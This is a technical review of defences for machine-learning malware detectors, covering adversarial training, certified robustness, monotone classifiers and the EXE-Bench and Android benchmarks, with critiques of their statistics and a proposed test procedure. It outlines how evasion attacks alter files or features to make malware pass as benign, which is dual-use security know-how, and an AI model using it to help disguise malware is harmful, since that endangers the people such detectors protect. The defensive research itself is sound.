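GreedyBlock gave better robustness and ordinary detection than training on all three real attacks, and used about one-sixteenth of the computing time. The paper's title exaggerates slightly, though, because 0.9 million seconds is about 258 hours, or nearly 11 days. The older method could finish in one to ten days on its cluster of servers, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs only one server.

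The training time in the table also leaves out the search for good settings. Lucas and colleagues trained with 125 combinations of settings and saved a model after each of three passes through the data, giving 375 models. They chose the most robust one by attacking all of them with the same 100 malicious files. Even if choosing the model this way did not bias the result, 17 successes in 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 26%.

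GreedyBlock also changes several things at once, so the comparison with earlier models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the misleading bytes and how much from dropout. Some of the trained models use dropout with no altered bytes and would be a suitable control.

### Finding the best model without attacking them all

Attacking all 375 models took several months, so Lucas and colleagues looked for proxies, quick measurements that predict how well a model will withstand the slower attacks. The proxies included the model's detection rate on unaltered malware, the size and smoothness of its gradients, and the success rate of the appending attack, which takes about five seconds per file. The researchers attacked some of the models in full, fitted a linear equation to predict the robustness of the others, and then attacked only the 10% predicted to be most robust.

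They tried three versions of this procedure:

- In the first, they attacked 81 models trained with a subset of the settings, and used the results to rank the other 294. This meant attacking 110 models in total.
- In the second, they first discarded models that detected less than 80% of unaltered malware. They then had to attack only 69.
- In the third, they also used the predictions to stop unpromising training runs early. This reduced the number of attacked models to 50 and the training by about 40%.

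All three almost always found the most robust model. Lucas and colleagues put the total computation at about 20% to 50% of what a full search would need. They acknowledge that someone using the procedure would have to attack the remaining models to know that it had found the best one.

The proxies seem better at rejecting weak models than at ranking strong ones. In the third version, the correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.86 after one pass through the training data, 0.64 after two, and 0.06 among the final 12 models. Some decline is normal when only similar models are left, but the final correlation is too low to help choose between them.

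The correlations for overall robustness are also slightly inflated, because the appending attack is both one of the proxies and one of the attacks used to measure robustness. Robustness here is one minus the highest success rate of any attack. A proxy can save time when drawing up a shortlist, but the published result should come from the full attacks. The equation would need refitting for a different kind of defence, especially one that might mask gradients.

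### Do the training samples have to be real programs?

GreedyBlock's success is relevant to a wider dispute about adversarial training for malware classifiers. Changing feature vectors is fast, but Pierazzi and colleagues showed that many altered vectors don't correspond to any working program. Training on them may teach a model to resist attacks that nobody can carry out, while leaving it vulnerable to practical attacks.

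*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) supports this concern with tests on three Android detectors: DREBIN, a neural-network version of it, and MaMaDroid. Retraining the detectors on attacks that altered real applications strengthened them against such attacks, but retraining on feature-space attacks did not.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) found an even sharper contrast in *How to Train your Antivirus*. They studied a type of model used in a commercial antivirus product, which classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Their method, AutoRobust, trains a software agent by trial and error to edit a report until the model labels it benign. The agent can add entries, such as files opened or commands run, and replace most kinds of entry, but it can't remove any. After each of 15 rounds of attacks, the researchers retrained the model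 on the edited reports, and each new round used a new agent trained against the updated model.

Another model, trained on changes computed from gradients, served as a comparison. The final test used a newly trained agent and a set of reports that were new to both the agent and the model.

| Training | Evaded with up to 1,000 changes | Evaded with up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
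|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training was nearly useless here. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which often leads to changes that are impossible or irrelevant for a real program. Poor training settings are another possible explanation. Testing the gradient-trained model against gradient attacks would help to separate the two, by showing whether it had learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on.

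Other results favour feature-space training. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019), Tong, Li and colleagues found that it had limited success with PDF malware detectors that rely on a document's structure but worked with those that rely on its content. In both cases it improved when it took account of conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. Erdemir and colleagues also found large gains against altered PDF files. GreedyBlock protected against real modified programs even though its training files could not run.

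The disagreement is partly about what "problem-space training" means. AutoRobust counts as problem-space training, but its agent edited sandbox reports rather than the programs themselves. Running a program in the sandbox took 150 seconds, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues calculated that training on real altered programs would have taken about seven years, compared with an average of 45 hours for edited reports. They worked out which report entries a working program could change, kept each edit consistent throughout the report, and checked the approach on a small number of real executions.

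AutoRobust, like the work on conserved features, is therefore better evidence for setting realistic limits on the changes than for building every training sample as a program. GreedyBlock's changes obey almost no realistic limits, but they resemble the test attacks in that both insert blocks of bytes optimised to mislead the model. The success of a defence seems to depend on whether its training covers the changes that attackers actually use. A feature-space method can cover them if someone has worked out what they are.

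This would also explain why training on altered pixel values did not protect a Windows detector from altered programs in a 2026 test by Li, Akil and Bertino. Small changes to pixels have little in common with inserted code. But realistic limits are not enough by themselves. A stronger feature-space search with no limit on changes still evaded AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA nearly every time.

### What a success rate of 0% shows

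A result of 0% means that one attack, with one list of permitted changes, failed on one set of files. AutoRobust's result at 1,000 changes is strong by that standard, because the average report had about 1,000 entries and the agent could in principle have changed that many. The researchers also trained a new agent for the final test, a much better check than reusing reports from earlier rounds.

Doubling the limit produced some successes, although Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that the success rate was always 0 on the held-out reports. They also prove that a model is robust with probability p if and only if the best possible agent succeeds with probability 1 − p. An agent trained for a limited time may not be the best possible one, so its failures give only an upper limit on robustness. Against the gradient-trained model, the agent did slightly worse with 2,000 changes than with 1,000,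 which shows that the search didn't always make full use of its budget.

The final agent also chose from the same list of edits as the agents used in training. The list excluded removing entries and changing the program's source code, though the malware's author could do both. The malware came from only three families, chosen because they still behave maliciously without a network connection. The result therefore can't show how the model would perform against other families or other kinds of change.

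Even for the attack under test, the true success rate may be above zero when the measured rate is zero. If the attack fails on all of n independently chosen files, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 files and 0.3% for 1,000. At a true rate of 3%, a service that receives 10,000 attacked files a day would miss about 300 of them.

### A test procedure

To find out whether adversarial training gives protection beyond the attack used in training, a tester can proceed as follows:

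1. Start every model from the same trained detector and give each the same amount of further training. Train one on ordinary files, one on randomly changed files and one on attacked files. The first two show how much of any improvement comes from extra training or from greater variety in the data.
2. Group the available attacks by what they change, such as instructions, added bytes or headers. Train one model on all the groups, and one more for each group with that group left out. With three groups this takes four training runs. Attack every model with every group and publish the full table.
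3. Keep at least one attack out of all the training runs and out of all decisions about settings. It should work differently from the others, because a second way of appending bytes is hardly a new attack.
4. Choose the settings on one set of malware and run the final attacks on another. If proxy measures narrow the field, attack every model on the shortlist in full.
5. Test well beyond the training budget. For a model trained on 1% file growth, reasonable points are 1%, 5%, 20% and 100%. Allow the test attack many more steps than the training attack.
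6. Reset each model's threshold after training, and report how much unaltered malware it then detects next to its detection rate at every attack budget.
7. Repeat the training with different random starting points if the cost allows, and report the spread.
8. Report the computing time for producing attacked samples, for training, for models tried and rejected, and for the final attacks. In the work on raw-byte detectors, attacking a single model in full took an average of 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days on one processor. A tester with less time than that should use fewer models before using weaker attacks.

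## Testing defences that guarantee robustness up to a budget

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A robustness certificate covers every possible search, including those nobody has tried. For a classifier f, a file x and a budget r, it guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

The file's certified radius is the largest r for which this holds, in the unit of the distance d. Certified accuracy at a budget is the share of test files that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least that budget.

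Certified accuracy on malware is a lower bound on the detection rate under the best possible attack within the budget, and the detection rate under any actual attack within that budget is an upper bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a defended version of MalConv. The model detected 85.2% of 500 malicious files under the strongest attack tested, which combined several kinds of insertion, and its certified accuracy for the same insertions was 81.6%. The detection rate under the best possible attack of that kind must therefore lie between 81.6% and 85.2%.

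The guarantee is only that the verdict stays the same, so a malicious file wrongly classified as benign can also have a large certified radius.

### Deleting bytes at random

RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, turns an ordinary classifier into a vote:

1. Copy the file and delete each byte with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Classify the bytes that remain.
3. Repeat this many times and record μ, the share of copies classified as malware.
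4. Label the file malware if μ is at least a threshold ν, normally one half.

The base classifier has to be trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way, because one trained only on intact files usually does badly on files with missing bytes.

Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the copy is the same as one made from the original file. The attacker can influence only the other copies, so μ falls by at most 1 − pʳ. The file is still labelled malware if μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ν, which gives a certified radius of

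r* = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p, rounded down

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, so the certified radius is measured in edit distance. When the defence deletes 99.5% of bytes, the radius is 21 bytes for a file with 60% malicious votes, 101 bytes for one with 90%, and at most 138 bytes, which requires a unanimous vote.

The next table shows their results on a public Windows dataset, where the undefended model was 98.9% accurate. The last column is the radius for a unanimous vote, calculated from the formula.

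| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median file is already at or close to the limit, so a better base classifier would hardly raise the median radius. Deleting more bytes would raise it, but accuracy drops sharply when 99.9% of bytes are deleted. Accuracy also fell more on a second dataset, where deleting 99% of bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

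Certifying robustness to a 4,096-byte insertion would require deleting about 99.983% of the file, leaving roughly 530 bytes of a 3 MB program. For a 1 MB insertion, about two bytes would remain.

Lowering the threshold for malware also extends the radius. Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of 582 bytes for malicious files without losing accuracy. By the formula, this means labelling a file as malware once about 5% of the votes are malicious. Benign verdicts then have much smaller radii, but attackers rarely want a harmless program flagged.

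Testing every possible deletion is infeasible, so the method estimates μ from a random sample and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. If all 1,000 sampled copies are classified as malicious, the 95% lower limit is 99.7% and the radius falls from 138 bytes to 137. If the limit is below the threshold, the method does not certify the file. Because μ is estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated probability.

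### Voting by chunks

Saha, Wang and colleagues (*DRSM*, 2024) and Gibert and colleagues use a vote with no randomness. They split the file into consecutive chunks of equal size, classify each chunk separately and take the majority verdict. An attacker who changes a few chunks can change only those chunks' votes.

For example, a 1 MB file (1,048,576 bytes) split into 32 chunks of 32,768 bytes might get 26 malicious votes and 6 benign ones. In the worst case, every chunk the attacker modifies switches from a malicious vote to a benign one, and every chunk the attacker appends adds a benign vote.

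| Attack | Malicious votes | Benign votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6 |
| 9 chunks changed | 17 | 15 |
| 10 chunks changed | 16 | 16 |
| 19 chunks appended | 26 | 25 |
| 20 chunks appended | 26 | 26 |

If a malware verdict requires a strict majority, an attacker can alter up to 9 chunks or append up to 19 without changing the verdict. Both research teams count a tie as malware, which raises these limits to 10 and 20. Appending is less effective per chunk because it adds a benign vote without removing a malicious one.

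The limit in bytes depends on the worst position for a continuous patch, which is starting on the last byte of a chunk. If the patch also fills the next eight chunks, it touches nine chunks with 1 + 8 × 32,768 = 262,145 bytes. Any continuous patch up to that length is safe under the strict rule. The published formula assumes that a patch of p bytes touches up to ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks of size z, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives a limit of 262,144 bytes, one byte lower than necessary.

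The guarantee covers these 262,145 bytes, a quarter of the file, only if they are next to each other. Ten single-byte changes in ten different chunks could produce a tie, and an eleventh could reverse the verdict even if ties count as malware. RS-Del can certify more than 100 edits scattered anywhere, but not a patch of 262,145 bytes. Neither guarantee includes the other, so ranking the two defences by the number of bytes they certify would be wrong.

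#### Certified accuracy depends on the chunk size

Saha and colleagues split MalConv's 2 MB input into 4 to 24 windows. They report certified accuracy for attacks that touch two windows, but the windows are much larger when there are fewer of them.

| Windows | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy, two windows touched | Approximate patch size covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.18% | 12.2% | 500 KB |
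| 8 | 97.79% | 40.85% | 250 KB |
| 24 | 90.24% | 53.97% | 85 KB |

Undefended MalConv scored 98.61%. Accuracy falls with more windows because each window is less likely to contain enough malicious content for a reliable vote. The certified figures rise partly because the budget in bytes shrinks.

The 12.2% is also hard to interpret because it covers both malicious and benign files. With four windows, changing two can turn a 4–0 malicious vote into a 2–2 tie, which still counts as malware. The same tie would overturn a benign verdict, so the method can't certify any benign file at this budget. If half the test files were malicious, as in the dataset they came from, the model certified about 24% of the malware.

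Gibert and colleagues express the budget as a percentage of each file's size. They used BODMAS programs of at most 1 MB. The defended MalConv model with 512-byte chunks had an accuracy of 96.06% on unaltered files, compared with 96.96% for the undefended model.

| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Certified accuracy, patch | Certified accuracy, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
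| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | – | 43.06% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

These defences have limits that better training can't change, because a patch covering half the file can overlap more than half the chunks, and an insertion as large as the original file can add as many votes as the original had.

#### Insertions that shift later bytes

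If the attacker inserts one byte at the start of the 1 MB file, every original byte moves one place along. Each chunk after the first now begins with the byte that used to end the chunk before it. The contents of all 32 chunks change, and the original final byte moves into a thirty-third.

The in-place formula would count this as a one-byte patch touching at most two chunks, but the attack can affect all 32 votes. Most votes may well stay the same, because each chunk still contains nearly the same bytes, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their description of the attacker, but their bound counts only the windows that a patch of the same length would touch, so it doesn't cover insertions that shift later bytes.

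Gibert and colleagues deal with this by padding the headers and each section with zero bytes until each fills a whole number of chunks. A new section then occupies its own chunks, and the other sections' chunks stay the same. If the attacker inserts bytes in the middle of a section, the padding doesn't protect the rest of that section. It also relies on reading the section boundaries correctly from a file the attacker has prepared.

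Their rule for appended bytes has a gap when the file doesn't end on a chunk boundary. Suppose a file has 32 chunks, 26 with malicious votes and 6 with benign votes, and the last chunk has a malicious vote but is one byte short. Appending 622,592 bytes fills that chunk and creates 19 more, so 20 chunks are affected. The rule certifies the file because the 26 malicious votes are at least the 6 benign votes plus the 20 affected chunks. But if the altered chunk switches its vote and the 19 new chunks have benign votes, the result is 25 malicious votes to 26 benign, and the file passes as benign. The padding step prevents this only if it leaves the end of the original file on a chunk boundary.

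A tester should attack certified files within their certified budgets, even though a proof implies that the attacks must fail. With a chunk vote, a single success means that the proof, the code or the description of the attack is wrong. With RS-Del, a success could also result from one of the rare errors that the sampling allows.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

Monotone detectors guarantee robustness to additions of any size. They use features that the attacker can only increase, and their score never falls when a feature increases, so detected malware stays detected however much the attacker adds.

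In the six-feature example from the first section, setting the three negative weights to zero makes the classifier monotone. The malicious application keeps its score of 2.0 whatever harmless components the attacker declares. But the legitimate messaging application's settings screen no longer lowers its score, which rises from −1.0 to 0.5 and causes a false alarm. Lowering the constant by 1 removes the false alarm but also makes the classifier miss malware whose only listed feature is the text-message permission.

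The tester has to check that added content can't lower the final malware score, because non-negative weights don't always prevent this. Herzog and colleagues made the weights non-negative in only the last layer of an Android neural network, and a white-box attack still evaded it every time because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. Gibert and colleagues describe a similar weakness in networks that convert separate benign and malicious outputs into probabilities. Even if all the weights are non-negative, added content can raise the benign output more than the malicious one.

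#### Windows detectors that are robust by design

Gimenez and colleagues prove that combining monotone features with a monotone classifier makes a detector robust to a specified set of transformations. They chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a digital signature. Their guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't have the source code.

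They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on some set of features. This result is of limited use because the proof builds those features from the scores of a detector that is already robust.

The training data had 12,000 malicious files from 120 families and 12,000 benign files. The test used 55,000 malicious files from 550 other families and 4,611 benign files. To measure robustness, Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 detected files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. They report detection as ROC AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one (random guessing gives 50%).

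| Detector | Features | ROC AUC | Files that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
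| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the 40 features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 to 21 percentage points and raised measured robustness by at most one point. Nearly all the robustness to these attacks came from the choice of features. Stronger attacks might reveal a larger difference in robustness between the models, since 60 seconds is a short search. With EMBER features, the monotone network had no guarantee because an attacker can lower many of those features, and it was easier to evade than the ordinary network.

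ERDALT, a framework by the same researchers, is designed to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Its first layer forms weighted sums of the original features, and training penalises any sum that an example attack lowers. For example, if attackers replace one system call with an equivalent, one count falls and another rises. The layer can add the two counts so that the replacement has no effect. A monotone network then classifies the file.

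This would be a guarantee if training included every change that an attacker could make to the features. But the defences were trained on 1,033 attacked examples, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust and do not claim a certificate. A simpler method, which discarded every feature that an example attack had lowered, did better with a random forest. Its AUC was 95.2% and none of the attacks succeeded, though with 200 files tested, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The training examples and the test attacks also seem to come from the same software package, so these results are weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

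#### Monotone multiple-instance learning for Android

Herzog and colleagues try to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detection with a different design, called MalSets. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a collection counts as positive if at least one item is positive. Here the collection is an Android app, and the items are the strings that DREBIN extracts from it.

A general-purpose text model converts each string into 3,072 numbers, and a small network reduces these to 200. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest value from any string in the app. The score is a weighted sum of these values, with non-negative weights. Adding a string can only raise the highest values or leave them unchanged, so the score can't fall. Only this last step has to be monotone, so the network before it can learn which strings look benign.

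The text model also lets MalSets process strings that were not in its training data. In the Hypercube data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year, and a fixed list of 10,000 features covered only about 27% of a typical app's strings.

Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, updating the detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table shows F1 scores without attacks, in per cent.

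| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network on fixed features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Highest value per position (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The guarantee lowers MalSets's F1 score by about a fifth, but MalSets still does slightly better than the ordinary versions of the three older designs.

Five attacks, each adding up to 100 pieces of benign code, never evaded the defended classifier. This is a check on the implementation but adds little evidence of robustness, because the proof already rules out evasion by attacks that only add code. The strongest of the five evaded the ordinary version about 96.5% of the time.

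MalSets' advantage was smaller in another test, where defenders could learn from the attacks. The attacker altered every malicious app, and some of the altered apps entered the monthly retraining. The ordinary version scored 36.7, or 30.3 if the attacker pushed each app further into the benign range to avoid selection for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4 in both cases. With no attacks, the ordinary version scored almost ten points higher than MalSets, so the guarantee is hard to justify unless attackers alter a large share of the malware.

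The guarantee doesn't cover removing or hiding malicious features. Replacing a suspicious call with another is a removal followed by an addition, so it isn't covered either. The guarantee also excludes poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by adding malicious features to benign apps.

A monotone detector also can't flag an app without flagging every other app that contains all the same features. The researchers found that this is a problem for 32% of the malware when the detector uses the fixed feature list and 3% when it reads every string.

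### Certified budgets and practical attacks

| Defence | Changes covered | Limit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | Any insertions, deletions and replacements | 138 bytes at the default threshold | Larger changes |
| Chunk vote | A continuous patch, or insertions that leave other chunks intact | Just under half the file for a patch; about the file's own size for an insertion | Small changes scattered over many chunks |
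| Monotone detector of Gimenez and colleagues | Listed transformations | None | Removing imports, which is possible with the source code |
| MalSets | Added strings | None | Removing or replacing malicious strings |

Practical attacks often exceed the first two limits. A 4,096-byte insertion is about 30 times the largest change RS-Del certifies at this setting, and some attacks in EXE-Bench inject megabytes. Adding 5 MB to the 1 MB file in the worked example would create 160 new chunks, more than enough to outvote the 26 malicious ones. Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell considerably once the inserted benign content was at least as large as the original file.

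A limit relative to file size also favours attackers with small programs. Inserting 10 kB into a 10 kB program is enough to remove the guarantee, and few systems would reject a file for growing to 20 kB.

A defence may still help beyond its certified budget. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del against six attacks with no limit on edits, four of which went well beyond that budget. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, and it reduced the success rate of displacement attacks by 20 percentage points.

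Gibert and colleagues report less favourable results for RS-Del. Against their combined attack, it detected 66.0% of the malware with MalConv, compared with 85.2% for the chunk vote. But they ran RS-Del with only 3% of the bytes deleted, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3%, the formula gives a certified radius of zero even for a unanimous vote. The comparison therefore doesn't show how RS-Del would perform at the settings its designers used.

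### What certified accuracy tells a buyer

Suppose a vendor advertises 90% certified accuracy for insertions of up to 20% of a file's size. Unlike an attack test, a sound proof of that figure guarantees that no attacker, whatever they know about the model, can use such insertions to reduce accuracy on the vendor's test files below 90%.

The figure doesn't show how the product will perform on newer malware, or how often attackers will stay within the budget. It also isn't a detection rate if the test set included benign files, because 90% on a balanced set could combine 100% on benign files with 80% on malware. Buyers should ask for certified detection on malware alone and for the false positive rate.

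Certificates can also be useful after an incident. Suppose a malicious file was classified as benign with a certified radius of 100 bytes. If investigators find that the attacker made it by changing 60 bytes of an earlier version, the classifier would have missed that version too. The changes therefore didn't cause the error, and the defender needs better detection of ordinary malware.

### The cost of voting

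RS-Del certifies a file by classifying on the order of 1,000 copies of it, each with some bytes deleted. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the 1,000 copies together contain about five times as many bytes as the original file, so the computation may be closer to five ordinary scans than to 1,000. RS-Del can use fewer copies for a verdict without a certificate.

Gibert and colleagues consider repeated voting on noisy copies too slow for real-time detection. Their own tests used only 20 copies of each file, but with 3% of the bytes deleted, the classifier still had to process the equivalent of more than 19 full-length files. Their objection may be weaker for RS-Del at high deletion rates, because the copies are much shorter. Timing scans on the buyer's hardware would show whether RS-Del is fast enough.

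A chunk vote reads each byte once, apart from padding. The file in the worked example needs 32 classifications. With 512-byte chunks it would need 2,048, which a graphics processor can run in batches. A monotone detector needs one classification. MalSets also has to convert each string with its text model, and the median app has 199 strings. A defender could store the results for strings that appear in many apps.

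## Using and judging shared benchmarks

Researchers who test their own detectors usually choose their own files, thresholds and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. A shared benchmark applies the same choices to every detector. But a poor choice then affects every result, and a small change to the scoring rules can change the ranking.

### How EXE-Bench combines four scores

For EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues randomly split 749,986 Windows files into 80% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 10% for testing. Six of the 30 detectors are ordinary models (boosted trees on EMBER features and five neural networks). The other 24 are certifiable versions of four of those networks. These versions classify a file by voting over chunks of it or over copies with some bytes removed or masked.

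Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** is the F1 score on the test files.
- **Stability** is the F1 score on newer files, averaged over ten periods and weighted by the number of files in each.
- **Robustness** is the normalised area under the curve of detection rate against edit distance.
- **Speed** is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file without a graphics processor.

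The overall score is the plain average of the four. The last column of the table leaves out speed.

| Detector | Accuracy | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Overall | Without speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (EMBER) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| BBDnn, vote over fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
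| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| BBDnn, byte deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

An average lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. For example, ResNet18, which almost any attack in the benchmark defeats, ranks above BBDnn with byte deletion. A buyer who needs robustness should first set a minimum robustness score and then compare only the detectors that meet it.

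The speed score has the largest effect on the ranking. Without it, BBDnn with byte deletion rises from 22nd place to 4th. The score also depends on the unit of time. A detector that takes about three seconds per file scores 0.05, but it would score 0.95 if time were measured in minutes. Whether three seconds is too slow depends on where the detector runs, so a fixed time limit for each use case would be easier to justify.

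Removing speed from the ranking doesn't change the top three, but removing the stability score puts BBDnn ahead of the boosted trees, 0.91 to 0.89. The trees' first place therefore depends on their performance on newer files rather than their tiny lead in robustness.

Ponte and colleagues also report correlations that make the ranking look more fragile than it is. They report a correlation of 0.25 between the original ranking and the ranking without speed, but the correlation calculated from their published scores is about 0.75. The published figures seem to measure how well each score agrees with the average of the other three. For accuracy, correlating the score with that average gives 0.53, which matches the published value.

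### What the robustness formula counts

The published formula for the detection rate at a budget ε is

DR(ε) = (number of attacked files with f(x′) = malware and d(x, x′) ≤ ε) / (number of attacked files)

Read literally, this can't produce a normal security evaluation curve. A file counts as detected only once the budget is large enough to include its attacked version, so the detection rate can rise with the budget but never fall. In the following invented example, an attack changes four malicious files that were all detected beforehand.

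| File | Bytes changed | Verdict after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Malware |
| 2 | 1,000 | Benign |
| 3 | 10,000 | Malware |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | Benign |

The next table compares the printed formula with the usual definition, which counts a file as detected unless it evades detection within the budget.

| Budget in bytes | Printed formula | Usual definition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 100% |
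| 1,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

The two agree only at the largest budget. The printed formula is probably not what Ponte and colleagues intended. They say that a robust detector scores 1, but under the formula even a detector that caught every attacked file would score less than 1.

The paper also describes approximating the area by running selected attacks, each with its own budget. The curve may therefore have one point per attack setting, showing the ordinary detection rate for that setting. This would be more sensible, but the curve could still rise if an attack with a larger budget worked less well than one with a smaller budget, unless each point shows the lowest detection rate reached so far. Anyone reusing the score should check which calculation the released code performs.

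Another problem is that the area is divided by the largest edit distance found in any attack on any detector. If someone adds an attack that makes larger changes, every existing score can change even though the detectors are the same. Fixing the largest budget in advance would prevent this.

### Which attacks determine the score

The robustness test uses 5,000 unpacked malware files and three kinds of attack, all guided by the detector's score. One overwrites part of an old header, one inserts up to 4,096 bytes, and one copies data sections from benign programs.

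The first two attacks hardly affect the score, because their changes cover a tiny part of an axis that reaches several megabytes. ResNet18 fails against both small attacks, but it scores 0.01 mainly because it also fails against the large ones.

The third attack normally penalises size, but Ponte and colleagues set the penalty to zero so that the attack would insert as much content as possible. An evasion recorded at 3 MB might therefore have been possible with 50 KB, so the curve can overstate robustness at smaller budgets. The score is a better measure of resistance to large insertions than of resistance across budgets.

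BBDnn may also be robust partly because much of the inserted content lies beyond its 100 KB input, but that can't be the whole explanation. AvastConv and NGramConv read only about 500 KB, yet they scored 0.01 and 0.06, lower than MalConv, which reads 2 MB. An attack with larger insertions near the start of the file would show how much BBDnn's short input protects it.

None of the attacks uses gradients, and the networks might score lower against attacks that do.

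#### Certifiable detectors and missing models

The 24 certifiable detectors faced only transfer attacks, which makes their test easier than that of the six ordinary detectors.

| Network | Robustness of the ordinary version | Robustness of its six certifiable versions |
|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

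For BBDnn and MalConv, the certifiable versions did worse despite the easier test, so attacking them directly would probably widen the gap. For the other two networks, most or all of the certifiable versions did better, but direct attacks might remove that advantage. The ordinary AvastConv is also a poor baseline, because its stability score was only 0.03.

The certifiable detectors didn't run as their designers intended, either. The byte-deletion and byte-masking models ran out of graphics memory on whole files, so Ponte and colleagues cut each file to the base network's input length. They used 100 copies per file but estimate that certified accuracy would need about 4,000, so the benchmark has no certified results. Its low scores for these methods don't contradict their guarantees, which cover much smaller changes than the attacks made.

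EXE-Bench includes no adversarially trained detectors. Ponte and colleagues explain that the fastest published method took 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, half the number in their training set. Some of the attack code needed for training was also unavailable or incomplete. These are reasonable grounds for leaving the method out, but they mean that the top detector in EXE-Bench is only the best of those without the most widely studied defence. The benchmark also leaves out transformers and detectors that need a disassembler.

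### The Android competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, ran the Robust Android Malware Detection competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the competition's rules and their detector, which won the first of the three tracks.

The training set contains 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 10% of them malicious. The first two tracks use 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector qualifies only if it flags at most 1% of the benign ones.

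- **Track 1** attacks DREBIN feature vectors, changing up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The detection rate at 100 changes decides the winner.
- **Track 2** changes real apps, again with a limit of 100 features.
- **Track 3** has no attacks. It measures F1 scores over four later periods, summarised as the area under time.

The attack in Track 1 starts with features from benign apps. It tries combinations of changes, keeps those that most reduce the detector's score, and recombines them. It can add any feature but remove only certain types. The attacker knows the features and sees the scores but doesn't know the model.

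| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
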